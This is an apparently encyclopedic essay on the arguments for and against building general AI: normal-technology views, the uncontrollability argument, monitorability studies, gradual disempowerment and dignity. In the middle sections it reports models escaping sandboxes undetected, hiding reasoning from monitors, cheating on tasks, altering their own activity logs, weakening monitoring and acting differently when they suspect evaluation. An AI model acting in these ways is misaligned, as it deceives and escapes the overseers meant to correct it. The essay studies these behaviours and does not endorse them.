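Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote the book *AI Snake Oil* (2024) about AI that does not and cannot do what its sellers promise. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) offers a broader theory. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are. It may transform society, but people should not think of it as a separate species. They mean this as a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it.

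Their doubts about AGI as a goal come from how technologies spread. In the keynote, Narayanan divided this process into four stages. Laboratories improve the models, companies turn them into products, early users learn what the products are good for, and then industries reorganise around them.

The last stage takes decades. When electricity arrived, factory owners tried replacing their steam engines with electric generators and leaving everything else alone, which did not work. It took them 40 years to learn to lay out the factory around an assembly line, which was possible because electric power can go anywhere in a building. They also had to change how they hired and trained workers. If AI follows the same course, no laboratory advance, including AGI, will transform the economy overnight.

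Narayanan and Kapoor refined this position in 2026. In the July keynote, Narayanan said that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a sharp break with the past, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Narayanan takes recursive self-improvement seriously and thinks a company could achieve it in the laboratory, but denies that it would automatically lead to humanlike AI, economic transformation or superintelligence.

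Narayanan also agreed that AGI has arrived in the sense that, even without better models, AI could transform the economy over a couple of decades as people deal with obstacles such as unreliability, outdated regulation and unwritten professional knowledge.

In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) used *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* to announce a nonprofit that will measure AI's progress towards self-improvement, among other things. They expect AI's abilities to keep growing quickly, but their first tests suggest that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research, since expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers the agents wrote.

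One claim in the July keynote has held up poorly. Narayanan said that language models seemed nowhere close to the great feats of human scientific creativity, in which someone finds a surprising connection between distant fields, and allowed for only a few exceptions in narrow domains. Four months later, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, as the blogger Zvi (2026) recounts in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. This was the most famous open problem in mathematics, so the proof is hard to treat as a narrow exception.

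The proof does fit another of Narayanan's claims, that AI does best at tasks where someone can check the answer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, argued in a comment that Zvi quotes that the methods behind the proof should work for anything people can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI. Narayanan expects near-term self-improvement to bring gains mainly in things that are easy to measure, like speed and efficiency. If Yudkowsky is right, the break that Narayanan allowed for could come soon, and the framework would no longer apply. Otherwise its central claim is largely unaffected, because a proof in number theory doesn't shorten a clinical trial or reorganise a hospital.

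Other critics object to an earlier step in the theory. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 essay, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. The journalist Derek Thompson remarked that cars changed the world but did not turn themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses. Kapoor and Narayanan replied to Thompson in May 2026 in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They said their views on misuse had never depended on slow adoption, since an attacker doesn't have to wait for an industry to reorganise. In their view, the danger of misuse depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more. They would rather strengthen the defences of hospitals, power grids and companies that sell synthetic DNA than restrict what AI companies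 can release.

From the opposite side, Watters (2026), a critic of educational technology, complains in *Refusing "Normal Technology"* that the word "normal" makes AI sound like one more step in an inevitable march of progress. Watters thinks AI still does not work as advertised and that people are free to refuse it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan disagree. They criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed, and give resistance to self-driving cars as an example, since they believe these cars are already safer than human drivers.

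### Does talk of catastrophe crowd out present harm?

In 2023 *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply, quotes the editors' view that fearmongering about existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, is not constructive. Other critics add that such talk suits technology companies. Researchers can test whether people who hear more about catastrophe care less about present harm, as the complaint implies.

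Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about distraction in three online experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. They randomly assigned participants to groups. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they differed in content but not in tone.

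The catastrophe headlines did make people more worried about catastrophe, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The table shows the same headlines' effect on ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group.

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
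| AI's capability to cause them (5-point scale) | +0.18 (first) | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood (10-point scale) | +0.36 (second) | +0.07 |
| Their impact if they happen (10-point scale) | −0.42 (second) | +0.11 |

Only one of these numbers is negative, though all of them should be if catastrophe distracted people from present harms. That drop of 0.42 narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of comparisons. It would have been the best evidence for the complaint, but it did not recur in the third and largest experiment. The only clearly significant result in the table is the rise of 0.18. In every group, people also thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than catastrophes.

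These experiments are strong evidence against the idea that a few alarming headlines make the public forget about bias or job losses. They are much weaker evidence about the effects of years of coverage, since each participant read five headlines once. They also don't show what happens among legislators and funders. A participant can rate both dangers as serious, but a committee with time for one hearing or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose. Hoes was rightly careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

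*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a later study, tested which messages move people more. It surveyed 1,063 respondents and concluded that concern rises when campaigners talk about nearby harms such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. It also argues that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public engagement. If so, campaigners who worry about extinction may be wasting some of their effort, but that is a different problem from drawing attention away from present harms.

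*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further than the experiments and recommends assuming that claims of distraction are false in general. At least one official report provides an example in its favour. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) has a section on products that fail to do what people expect and reprints Raji and colleagues' taxonomy of failures.

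Whether the two concerns compete probably depends on what someone is asking for. A law requiring independent tests before release could catch both faulty products and dangerous ones, so its supporters can cite both concerns without weakening their case. A foundation that can afford only one grant, for work on either biased hiring software or loss of control, has to choose. Surveys of the public can't show how often talk of extinction decides that choice.

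## The argument that general AI should not be built because it could not be controlled

Some opponents of general AI do not think the goal is vague or that present systems are overrated. They expect engineers to succeed, and they fear that people would then be unable to correct or shut down what the engineers had made. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. General agents will become more capable than the people who oversee them.
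2. Training does not reliably give an agent the goals its developers intended.
3. Many different goals would give a capable agent a reason to resist correction.
4. A failure of control might be irreversible.
5. So nobody should build such agents until someone shows how to control them, or nobody should build them at all.

The argument applies most directly to superintelligence. An agent only as capable as the people in charge of it might be no harder to manage than a clever employee, although unlike an employee it could make a thousand copies of itself. To rule out human-level AI as well, the argument must include a further prediction, such as Gubrud's that reproducing human intelligence would probably mean surpassing it.

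### Yudkowsky and Soares, and Aguirre

The best-known version is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they hold that the "default outcome" of building superhuman AI is that people lose control of it. "Default" means that this does not require an unusual mistake or an intent to harm. Developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers until its behaviour scores well, rather than by writing in its goals, and nobody can reliably read its goals from those numbers. If the goals came out slightly wrong, a very capable agent might seek the land and electricity that people need to live, even if harming people was not one of its goals.

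Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, reaches a similar conclusion. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) wants to prevent the development of both AGI and superintelligence, and to build tools instead. He writes on the essay's website that, on the present course, "we will lose control of" powerful AI.

Aguirre's paper *Control Inversion* argues that winning a race to superintelligence would leave a company or government with less power than it started with. Companies and governments want superintelligence because they expect to be the ones using it. Aguirre counts people as having meaningful control of a system only if they can understand it, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, overrule its decisions and shut it down in an emergency.

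He gives three reasons why people could not do these things with a superintelligence. First, they would be trying to control something faster and better at strategy than they are, so whatever constraints they began with would eventually fail. Second, competition pushes developers to hand over more decisions and skimp on safeguards. The third reason is the most distinctive, because it applies even to a system that might want exactly what people want. Such a system would still think too fast and in too much depth for anyone to supervise it meaningfully. People would be like a minister with one minute to approve each thousand-page plan, who can refuse to sign but has left the running of the ministry to the people writing the plans.

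Aguirre's standard for control is demanding, and people accept less control in other areas. No president understands everything the civil service does, for example. This is tolerable because officials are about as clever as the president, have limited time and watch one another. A superintelligence might have none of these limits, so the comparison supports the case for human-level AI more than the case for superintelligence.

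### "Not yet" and "never"

People who accept the argument disagree about how long a refusal should last. Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques", though they sound absolute. The careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, in *If someone builds it, does everyone die?* (2026), also reads their claim as being about "the current trajectory". Strictly, then, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligence should not be built yet, although they expect no solution soon and want an international ban in the meantime.

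Aguirre calls meaningful control of superintelligence "essentially unattainable". Even if the AI were better trained, people would still think too slowly to keep up with it.

Someone who says general AI should not be built yet should be able to say what evidence would change their mind. This is hard because showing that a system stays within its limits when it is too weak to break them does not show what a stronger system would do, and testing the stronger system means building it first. If evidence from weaker systems could never count, "not yet" would mean "never". People who hold this view therefore have to accept some indirect evidence, such as a proven method for reading a model's goals from its internal workings.

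### Can overseers keep up?

Agents are becoming more capable. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that these models took 30 hours to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can check. METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1, released two months earlier, on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it probably could not fully automate AI research.

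An overseer can be less capable than the agent it oversees, just as an auditor does not have to be able to run the company, but it must be able to see what the agent is doing. Developers typically have one AI agent watch another, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release. The watching agent reads both the other agent's actions and its chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem.

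*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al., May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight was likely to change, and warned that its foundations would probably erode unless someone intervened. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., December 2026) reported that many of the properties monitoring depends on were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

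凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the December study, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing down any steps, including some that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model could only manage problems that would take such a student six minutes. A model that can do this much unwritten reasoning can also do more planning that no monitor can read. Recent models were also better at leaving a topic out of their written reasoning when AISI told them to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

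In another test, AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, enclosures that limit what a program can reach. A monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. A pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, escaped the weakest sandbox undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, and it refused in 64% of its runs overall. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, about one in six runs there ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps.

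This is good evidence that oversight is getting harder, but much weaker evidence about what models do unasked, because AISI told these models to hide things or escape. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehaviour that is hard to conceal or takes a lot of reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) give a partial explanation. They found that the better a model predicts text, the better it reasons without writing anything down. Developers deliberately improve text prediction because most of a model's other abilities depend on it. The researchers call their measures imperfect, but conclude that written reasoning will become less useful to monitors as models become more intelligent.

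### Does training give agents the goals developers intend?

Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to natural selection. Selection favoured human ancestors who ate energy-rich food, and they evolved a taste for sweetness. Their descendants now satisfy that taste with sweeteners that contain almost no energy. Training also rewards behaviour, and different goals could produce the same good behaviour in training but very different behaviour elsewhere.

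Critics dispute how closely training resembles natural selection. Developers can test a model in thousands of situations and retrain it when they dislike the results, whereas natural selection involved no check on anyone's desires. In "Unfalsifiable stories of doom", Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu object instead that the argument cannot be tested. Their objection has some force, because if good behaviour in today's models is no evidence about superintelligence, bad behaviour cannot be much evidence either. But the claim about training also applies to existing models, so people can test it on them.

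The clearest test is how often agents cheat, meaning they get a good score without doing the job properly. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup launched in December 2026, measures this in 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The table gives rates for 8 of the 20 models Gray Swan tested. Some of the figures come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

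| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The low cheating rates at the top of the table suggest that training can instil good behaviour, but the rates at the bottom suggest that developers haven't solved the problem. Even the best rate, 0.8% of runs, would mean 8,000 cheats in a million tasks if ordinary work resembled these scenarios. A low rate could also mean that an agent has learned when cheating gets caught, rather than that it has no wish to cheat.

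Cheating makes abilities harder to measure too. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. A model may therefore seem to have solved a hard task when it has only exploited a flaw in the test. Learning to cheat may also lead to worse behaviour. InternetUA mentions Anthropic research from August, which found that models that learned to cheat in training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

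Newer models do not always behave better than older ones. In AISI's September 2026 simulations, GPT-6 Astra took unauthorised actions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Two months later, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's table. The two tests measure different things, so the second result does not show whether OpenAI fixed the problem.

Failures have also happened outside simulations. In the summer of 2026, several organisations disclosed that AI agents under test had acted against real outside people or systems without authorisation. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) discuss such incidents.

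### Would a capable agent resist correction?

An agent can have a reason to avoid shutdown even without a survival instinct. An agent whose goal is to keep a warehouse stocked can't do that once someone switches it off, and it will do it less well if someone gives it a different goal. The same reasoning applies to many other goals, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares do not think it matters much which wrong goal an agent ends up with.

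The argument needs more assumptions than it first appears to, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets out in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*. For an AI to choose rationally to take over, it must be able to make and follow plans, have goals that taking over would serve, and be in a situation that makes the attempt worthwhile, which includes a realistic chance of success. An AI that cared only about finishing today's task, or that strongly objected to deceiving people, might have no reason to try. Developers can also change an AI's situation, for instance by making success less likely.

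The evidence that general AI could not be controlled is thin. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's agents tried to alter records of their own activity and to weaken the monitoring of internal work. This looks like resistance to oversight, but the agents openly described what they were doing in their written reasoning, and METR found no sign that they had successfully tampered with that reasoning. A single agent that interferes with a log to finish a job is also very different from one that plans for months to escape human control.

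### Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.2

The best case for optimism comes from Anthropic's models. The technology site XenoSpectrum (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they had tested, but that newer models behaved better. In November, Anthropic rated the new model's risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low.

It is unclear how much of the improvement is genuine. In 96% of runs in one AISI test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Anthropic also examined the model's internal workings during its own audits. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that Anthropic linked the model's sense of being tested to a concrete choice it made in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.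 A model that suspects a test might behave better because someone is watching, or worse because nobody can get hurt. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or suspicion of a test explains why models after Mythos 5 behaved better.

Anthropic had previously rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as very low. Its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, rates the risk as low rather than very low because newly disclosed incidents had made the company less certain.

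Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives the reasoning behind these ratings. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that its models have severe hidden faults that affect their behaviour everywhere. If they did, it thinks its safeguards would only be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. So the reassurance comes mostly from the belief that the models are not seriously misaligned. Anthropic does not claim that it could reliably control a model that worked against it, which is the situation that worries Yudkowsky, Soares and Aguirre. It also acknowledges that dangerous abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

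Outsiders have checked this reasoning only lightly. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto their review but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

### Could people recover from a failure?

The argument that an AI takeover would be irreversible rests partly on history. *Precedents for the unprecedented*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that when a cleverer and better organised group arrives somewhere, it usually rearranges the place to suit itself, and the people already there cannot undo the change. However, the newcomers could live without the people they displaced. AI systems still depend on people to run power stations and replace broken chips, and a takeover could last only if that dependence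 ended first.

A review in Lawfare, a legal and security publication, lists three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares's book leaves open: how hard it is to align an AI with human wishes, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The last question bears on irreversibility because people can learn from smaller failures if those come first. After its own incident, for example, AISI paused its riskiest tests, tightened access to the internet and introduced live monitoring. By October it had resumed most of its testing.

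Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that this kind of learning stops working when it matters most. So far, people have tested safeguards only on systems too weak to defeat humanity. The first system strong enough to do so will also be the first real test, and people may not get a second try. This is the best part of their case, and better behaviour in current models does not answer it. But the argument depends on the change being abrupt. If capabilities grow gradually and many systems are in use at once, the first attempt to escape control might come from a system that others could still contain.

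### How likely is a catastrophe?

Experts' estimates of the risk vary widely. Yudkowsky and Soares regard disaster as nearly certain if someone builds superintelligence by present methods. In a late 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, Katja Grace and colleagues found a median estimate of 5% for outcomes as bad as human extinction. Depending on the wording of the question, 38% to 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. People who share MIRI's worry also disagree about what to do. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2025) contrasts MIRI with "incrementalists", who favour a moderate, cautious approach and want to keep working with industry and government.

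These estimates are opinions about something that has never happened, so they are poor evidence for any particular probability. But one can argue for "not yet" without being as confident as Yudkowsky and Soares. Few people would board an aeroplane with a 5% chance of crashing if a safer one might leave later. Someone who accepts the 5% estimate and still wants to build general AI now has to argue that waiting would not make it safer, or that the benefits are worth the risk. Arguing for "never" is much harder, because it requires showing that no future discovery could make the risk acceptable.

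### Opposite fears, the same refusal

Yudkowsky, Soares and Aguirre fear machines too capable for people to control, whereas Dennett feared that people would give machines more authority than their competence justified. All four conclude that nobody should make general agents, but Dennett's main reason was that such an agent would have too little to lose for anyone to rely on its promises. He touched on the argument about control only in passing.

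Progress in AI affects the two fears in opposite ways. If a medical system came to understand its patients as well as a good doctor does, Dennett would have less reason to worry about doctors trusting it, but Yudkowsky and Soares would have more reason to worry, because a system that understands people that well is also better able to manipulate them.

It is sometimes hard to tell which fear applies. The agent that deleted another team's file may not have understood that anyone needed it, which is the failure Dennett worries about, or it may have understood and deleted the file anyway. Dennett's licensing exam, in which operators must show that they can find a system's gaps, might catch the first kind of failure but would do little about the second, because the agent's understanding would have no gap to find.

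## Reasons to refuse even a general AI that obeys

Suppose engineers solved the control problem, so that a general AI worked towards whatever goals people gave it and stopped when told to. Yudkowsky and Soares would have much less to fear from such a machine, but other opponents would still object. Some worry that it would harm people's freedom, bargaining power or dignity, and others that people might mistreat it.

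### A kind master is still a master

In 1970, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, said that once computers got control, people would survive only if the computers allowed it. With luck, he said, "they might decide to keep us as pets". Much of the writing on AI risk since then has asked how to make sure that a powerful AI would treat people kindly. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that kindness would not be enough.

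Sparrow takes his idea of freedom from the philosopher Philip Pettit. On Pettit's account, one party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, meaning that nothing forces it to consider the other's interests or opinions. This is domination even if the power is never used. Pettit's example is a horse whose rider lets it wander wherever it likes but could pull on the reins at any moment. A democratic government also interferes in people's lives, but citizens can challenge its decisions and, in the last resort, overthrow it. Nobody could overthrow a superintelligence, so people would have only as much freedom as it chose to allow them.

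Sparrow considers two solutions. The AI could act like a civil service, asking people what they want and doing it, but it would listen only because it wanted to. Or its designers could make it incapable of ever wanting to harm people. Sparrow doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, and points out that making its motives permanent would also make permanent any mistake in its idea of what is good for people.

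Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that the same argument would give people a reason to want God not to exist. God, as many philosophers conceive him, is perfectly good but could interfere in anyone's life, and nobody could remove him from power. Luck thinks the argument sets the standard for freedom too high. He imagines that people corrupted by luxury decide to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten them. An AI that could never act against human interests would let them, whereas a friendly AI with the power to refuse would stop them. Luck thinks the second future is clearly better. He concludes that people should want as much freedom as they can have while the right kind of agent can still stop them for the right reasons. He isn't confident that a friendly AI would be that kind of agent.

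Luck's example shows that other things can outweigh freedom, which Sparrow accepts, but it doesn't show that domination is harmless. The comparison with God also overlooks the fact that people choose whether to build a superintelligence but have no say in whether God exists. Someone could be glad that a good God exists and still think it reckless to try to build an equivalent.

A bigger difficulty is that Sparrow's machine is friendly but not obedient. If people really could overrule an AI and shut it down, it would pass Pettit's test and would not dominate them, but its owners still might. A company whose general AI carried out every order could use it to interfere in other people's lives as the company pleased, and those people could not switch the AI off. Sparrow comes close to this point when he suggests that writers on friendly AI neglect domination partly because their funders already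 have vast power over the people who use their products. This is the version of the argument that would still apply if the control problem were solved, but shared ownership or strict laws might answer it without anyone giving up general AI.

### When institutions no longer need people

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025) that humanity could lose power permanently without any AI seizing it. They reason that institutions serve people partly because they need people's help. States need workers to tax and soldiers to fight, and companies need employees. On one version of the argument, democracy spread because countries that educated their citizens and gave them a say had stronger economies and armies. If AI could do the work and the fighting, institutions would lose this reason to serve people.

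Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, summarises how this would happen. In the economy, AI replaces workers and then the people who make economic decisions. In culture, AI produces most of what people read and watch. In politics, AI runs an efficient state in which citizens no longer take part. None of these steps requires the AI to disobey. A firm might replace its staff only because its competitors had, and its AI would do exactly what the firm asked.

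*Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that before people compete with independent AI agents, they will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If these teams win because they are faster, but the assistants steer their work away from what people value, more and more important work will drift away from it too. On this account, people who rely on an assistant's judgement don't necessarily lose power, just as a patient who follows a doctor's advice is still in charge.

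In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson thinks the most convincing versions of the argument for gradual disempowerment rely on either misaligned AI or power concentrating in a few people. If AI systems were loyal to their owners, people without wages could have their AI invest for them. And if a government's AI began to push its leaders aside, the leaders would presumably notice and change its goals.

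Defenders of the argument answer both points. Investments are safe only while the state protects them. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but everyone would be in the position of a pensioner, who may have nothing to fall back on if he loses his pension. Loyal AI systems also might not solve problems that need collective agreement. Each country's AI could correctly advise that the country would lose by slowing down alone.

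Defenders also compare the human future to the position of the British King, who has little say in the many things officials still do in his name. But the way British kings lost their power looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual one. Parliament fought Charles I and had him executed, and his son James II lost the throne after another struggle.

Jedlička objects more generally that these scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. People who expect to lose power usually organise to prevent it, and they can act before the threat arrives, just as customers who expect a bank to fail can cause its failure by withdrawing their money. Jedlička therefore expects conflict over AI, perhaps severe, well before any gradual decline could be complete.

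This is a good reason to doubt that people would gradually lose power without resisting, but a weaker reason to think their resistance would succeed. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose that kind of leverage. If they are right, resistance has to come early, while people's work is still needed.

This argument applies directly to human-level AI, unlike Sparrow's. A machine only has to be about as good as people, and cheaper, to take their place in the economy.

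### What would general AI be for?

In a 2022 post, *On Artificial General Intelligence*, the philosopher Heather Douglas complained that people discuss the arrival of AGI as if it were an asteroid strike. Someone would have to choose to build it, so the first question should be why. Douglas thought narrow AI had succeeded at jobs like screening tissue for cancer because developers could tell success from failure, which let them train a system and keep checking it. Nobody has a list of every mental task that matters to people, and nobody can define success for some of them, such as ethics.

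Douglas also thought an AGI would lack the experiences that teach people what is important, such as grief, fear, the disapproval of others and the knowledge that they will die. Douglas believed that even if engineers could make failure physically painful for a machine, they could not make it emotionally painful. Such a machine would have no sense of what is at stake for people, and Douglas saw little reason to want one.

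A commenter replied that a machine could learn from any measure of success, such as a company's profits in a simulation, and that training on many such goals would produce a more general system. The commenter also noted that GPT-3, a language model trained only to predict the next word, had learned to translate and play some chess. Later systems have strengthened this reply. Douglas had given automated driving as an example of a more general application that had yet to prove itself, and Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan now believe self-driving cars are safer than human drivers.

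Obedience weakens Douglas's argument further, because an obedient general AI would not need one definition of success for everything. The person using it would supply a task each time, as an employer does with a new assistant. Cases are harder when the user can't judge the answer either, as when someone asks for a fair way to divide an inheritance but might not recognise one.

*What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a draft chapter from Stellenbosch University, raises a similar doubt about superintelligence. It argues that intelligence is not a single scale on which more is always better. Bats, caterpillars and chimpanzees each have abilities that suit their lives, and extra abilities can be a burden if they use extra energy or produce more information than the animal can sort through. So anyone who promises that superintelligence will end poverty or fix the climate should explain which abilities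 would achieve this and how.

The chapter gives three reasons why an AI with every possible ability would not help much in the foreseeable future. Nobody knows how to build even human-level AI from current methods, nobody knows how to get from there to an AI with every possible ability, and such a system might need so much computing time that its answers would come too late. A useful superintelligence would have to be more limited and much closer to human ways of thinking.

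According to the chapter, there is no good reason to assume that fluency with language can turn into scientific creativity, but language models have since helped mathematicians find important new proofs. The chapter's demand for specifics is still fair, because a cleverer machine might design a cheaper power station but could not make voters accept one near their homes.

The chapter says there are good reasons to try to build human-level general AI, and even to take some risks in doing so. For example, such an AI could do dangerous work and drudgery. The chapter therefore supports stopping at human level, if that is possible.

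### Machines that might suffer

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger worries that the machines themselves might suffer. In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), he called for a global moratorium until 2050 on research that directly aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He wanted researchers to use the time to learn what consciousness and suffering are, and governments to adjust the restrictions as knowledge improved.

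Metzinger proposed four conditions for suffering. A being has to be conscious, have a sense of itself, be in states it experiences as bad, and be unable to step back from those states and see them as mere products of its own mind. A future AI might meet all four conditions without its makers intending it, and they could then copy it millions of times. Metzinger thought people should not risk creating suffering on that scale while they understood so little about it.

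Controlling a system does not answer this objection and could make the problem worse. An obedient system that suffered would keep working if someone told it to, and its developers could train it never to complain.

The weak point is the phrase "knowingly risks". Someone who agrees with Searle that a program alone can't produce a mind will see no risk in any ordinary software, while someone who thinks that doing the right things is enough for a mind may see a risk in most advanced AI. Without an agreed theory, the moratorium could cover almost nothing or almost everything. Metzinger argues that this ignorance is a reason to wait. That is reasonable if waiting does little harm, but general AI might relieve a great deal of suffering in people and animals.

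Metzinger's argument for the moratorium also gives no reason to refuse a general AI that isn't conscious, and Dennett accepted that very intelligent systems could be unconscious.

The idea has public support, at least in the United States. Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues found that 69% of American adults in 2023 supported a ban on sentient AI, compared with 63% for a ban on AI smarter than humans. These respondents may not have shared Metzinger's reasons, since people can want to ban sentient machines out of fear rather than pity.

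### Human dignity

Religious critics argue from the worth of the human person. Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, one of the most authoritative kinds of papal letter, to protecting the human person in the age of AI (*Magnifica Humanitas*, May 2026). According to Catholic World News, he told AI scientists in October that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight. He also warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility.

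Dennett opposed artificial colleagues for a similar reason, though he was an atheist and based his argument on what a machine could lose. Metzinger's concern points in the opposite direction, because if a machine could suffer, it would be hard to defend refusing it any legal protection, whoever was responsible for building it.

The Catholic argument for dignity provides only limited grounds for opposing general AI. *Antiqua et Nova*, a Vatican document from January 2025, holds that a person's worth does not depend on skills or achievements. If so, a machine that matched people at every skill would not reduce their worth. It could still change how people treat one another if, for example, employers and governments valued people only for work that machines now did better. That is a reason to protect people who lose their jobs and to keep judges and doctors accountable. It becomes a reason not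 to build general AI only if those protections would fail, as Kulveit and colleagues expect. In October, the Pope asked institutions, especially international ones, to put known ethical principles into practice, which is a call to govern AI rather than give it up.

### Who may decide?

Several companies have already decided to try to build general AI. Someone who rejects every argument above might still think these companies had no right to make that decision.

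Companies can reply that inventors do not usually ask permission, that nobody voted on the internet, and that elected governments can pass laws against general AI at any time. But people can decline to buy most new products, whereas nobody could opt out of an economy that general AI had changed. The military historian Alex Roland, whom Jedlička cites, compares a new technology to an open door that people may choose not to walk through. With general AI, a few companies might make that choice for everyone.

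Refusing to build general AI would also impose a choice on everyone, including patients it might have helped cure. We should therefore ask which bodies have the authority to impose either choice. Legislatures have a stronger claim than company boards because voters can remove legislators. A legislature can also lift a ban later, while general AI would be very hard to withdraw once hospitals and armies depended on it. However, no single legislature has full authority, because an AI built in one country would affect people who cannot vote there.

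Opinion polls can show whether companies are acting with public support, though they can't settle whether to build general AI. The table gives four polls from 2025. Gallup ran its poll with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American competitiveness. ControlAI, which was YouGov's client, and the Future of Life Institute both campaign against superintelligence.

| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
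|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June | 5,023 US adults | Does the growing use of AI in daily life make you more concerned or more excited? | 50% more concerned, 10% more excited |
| Gallup, April–May | 3,128 US adults | Should government keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or put speed first even if that means fewer rules? | 80% keep rules, 9% put speed first |
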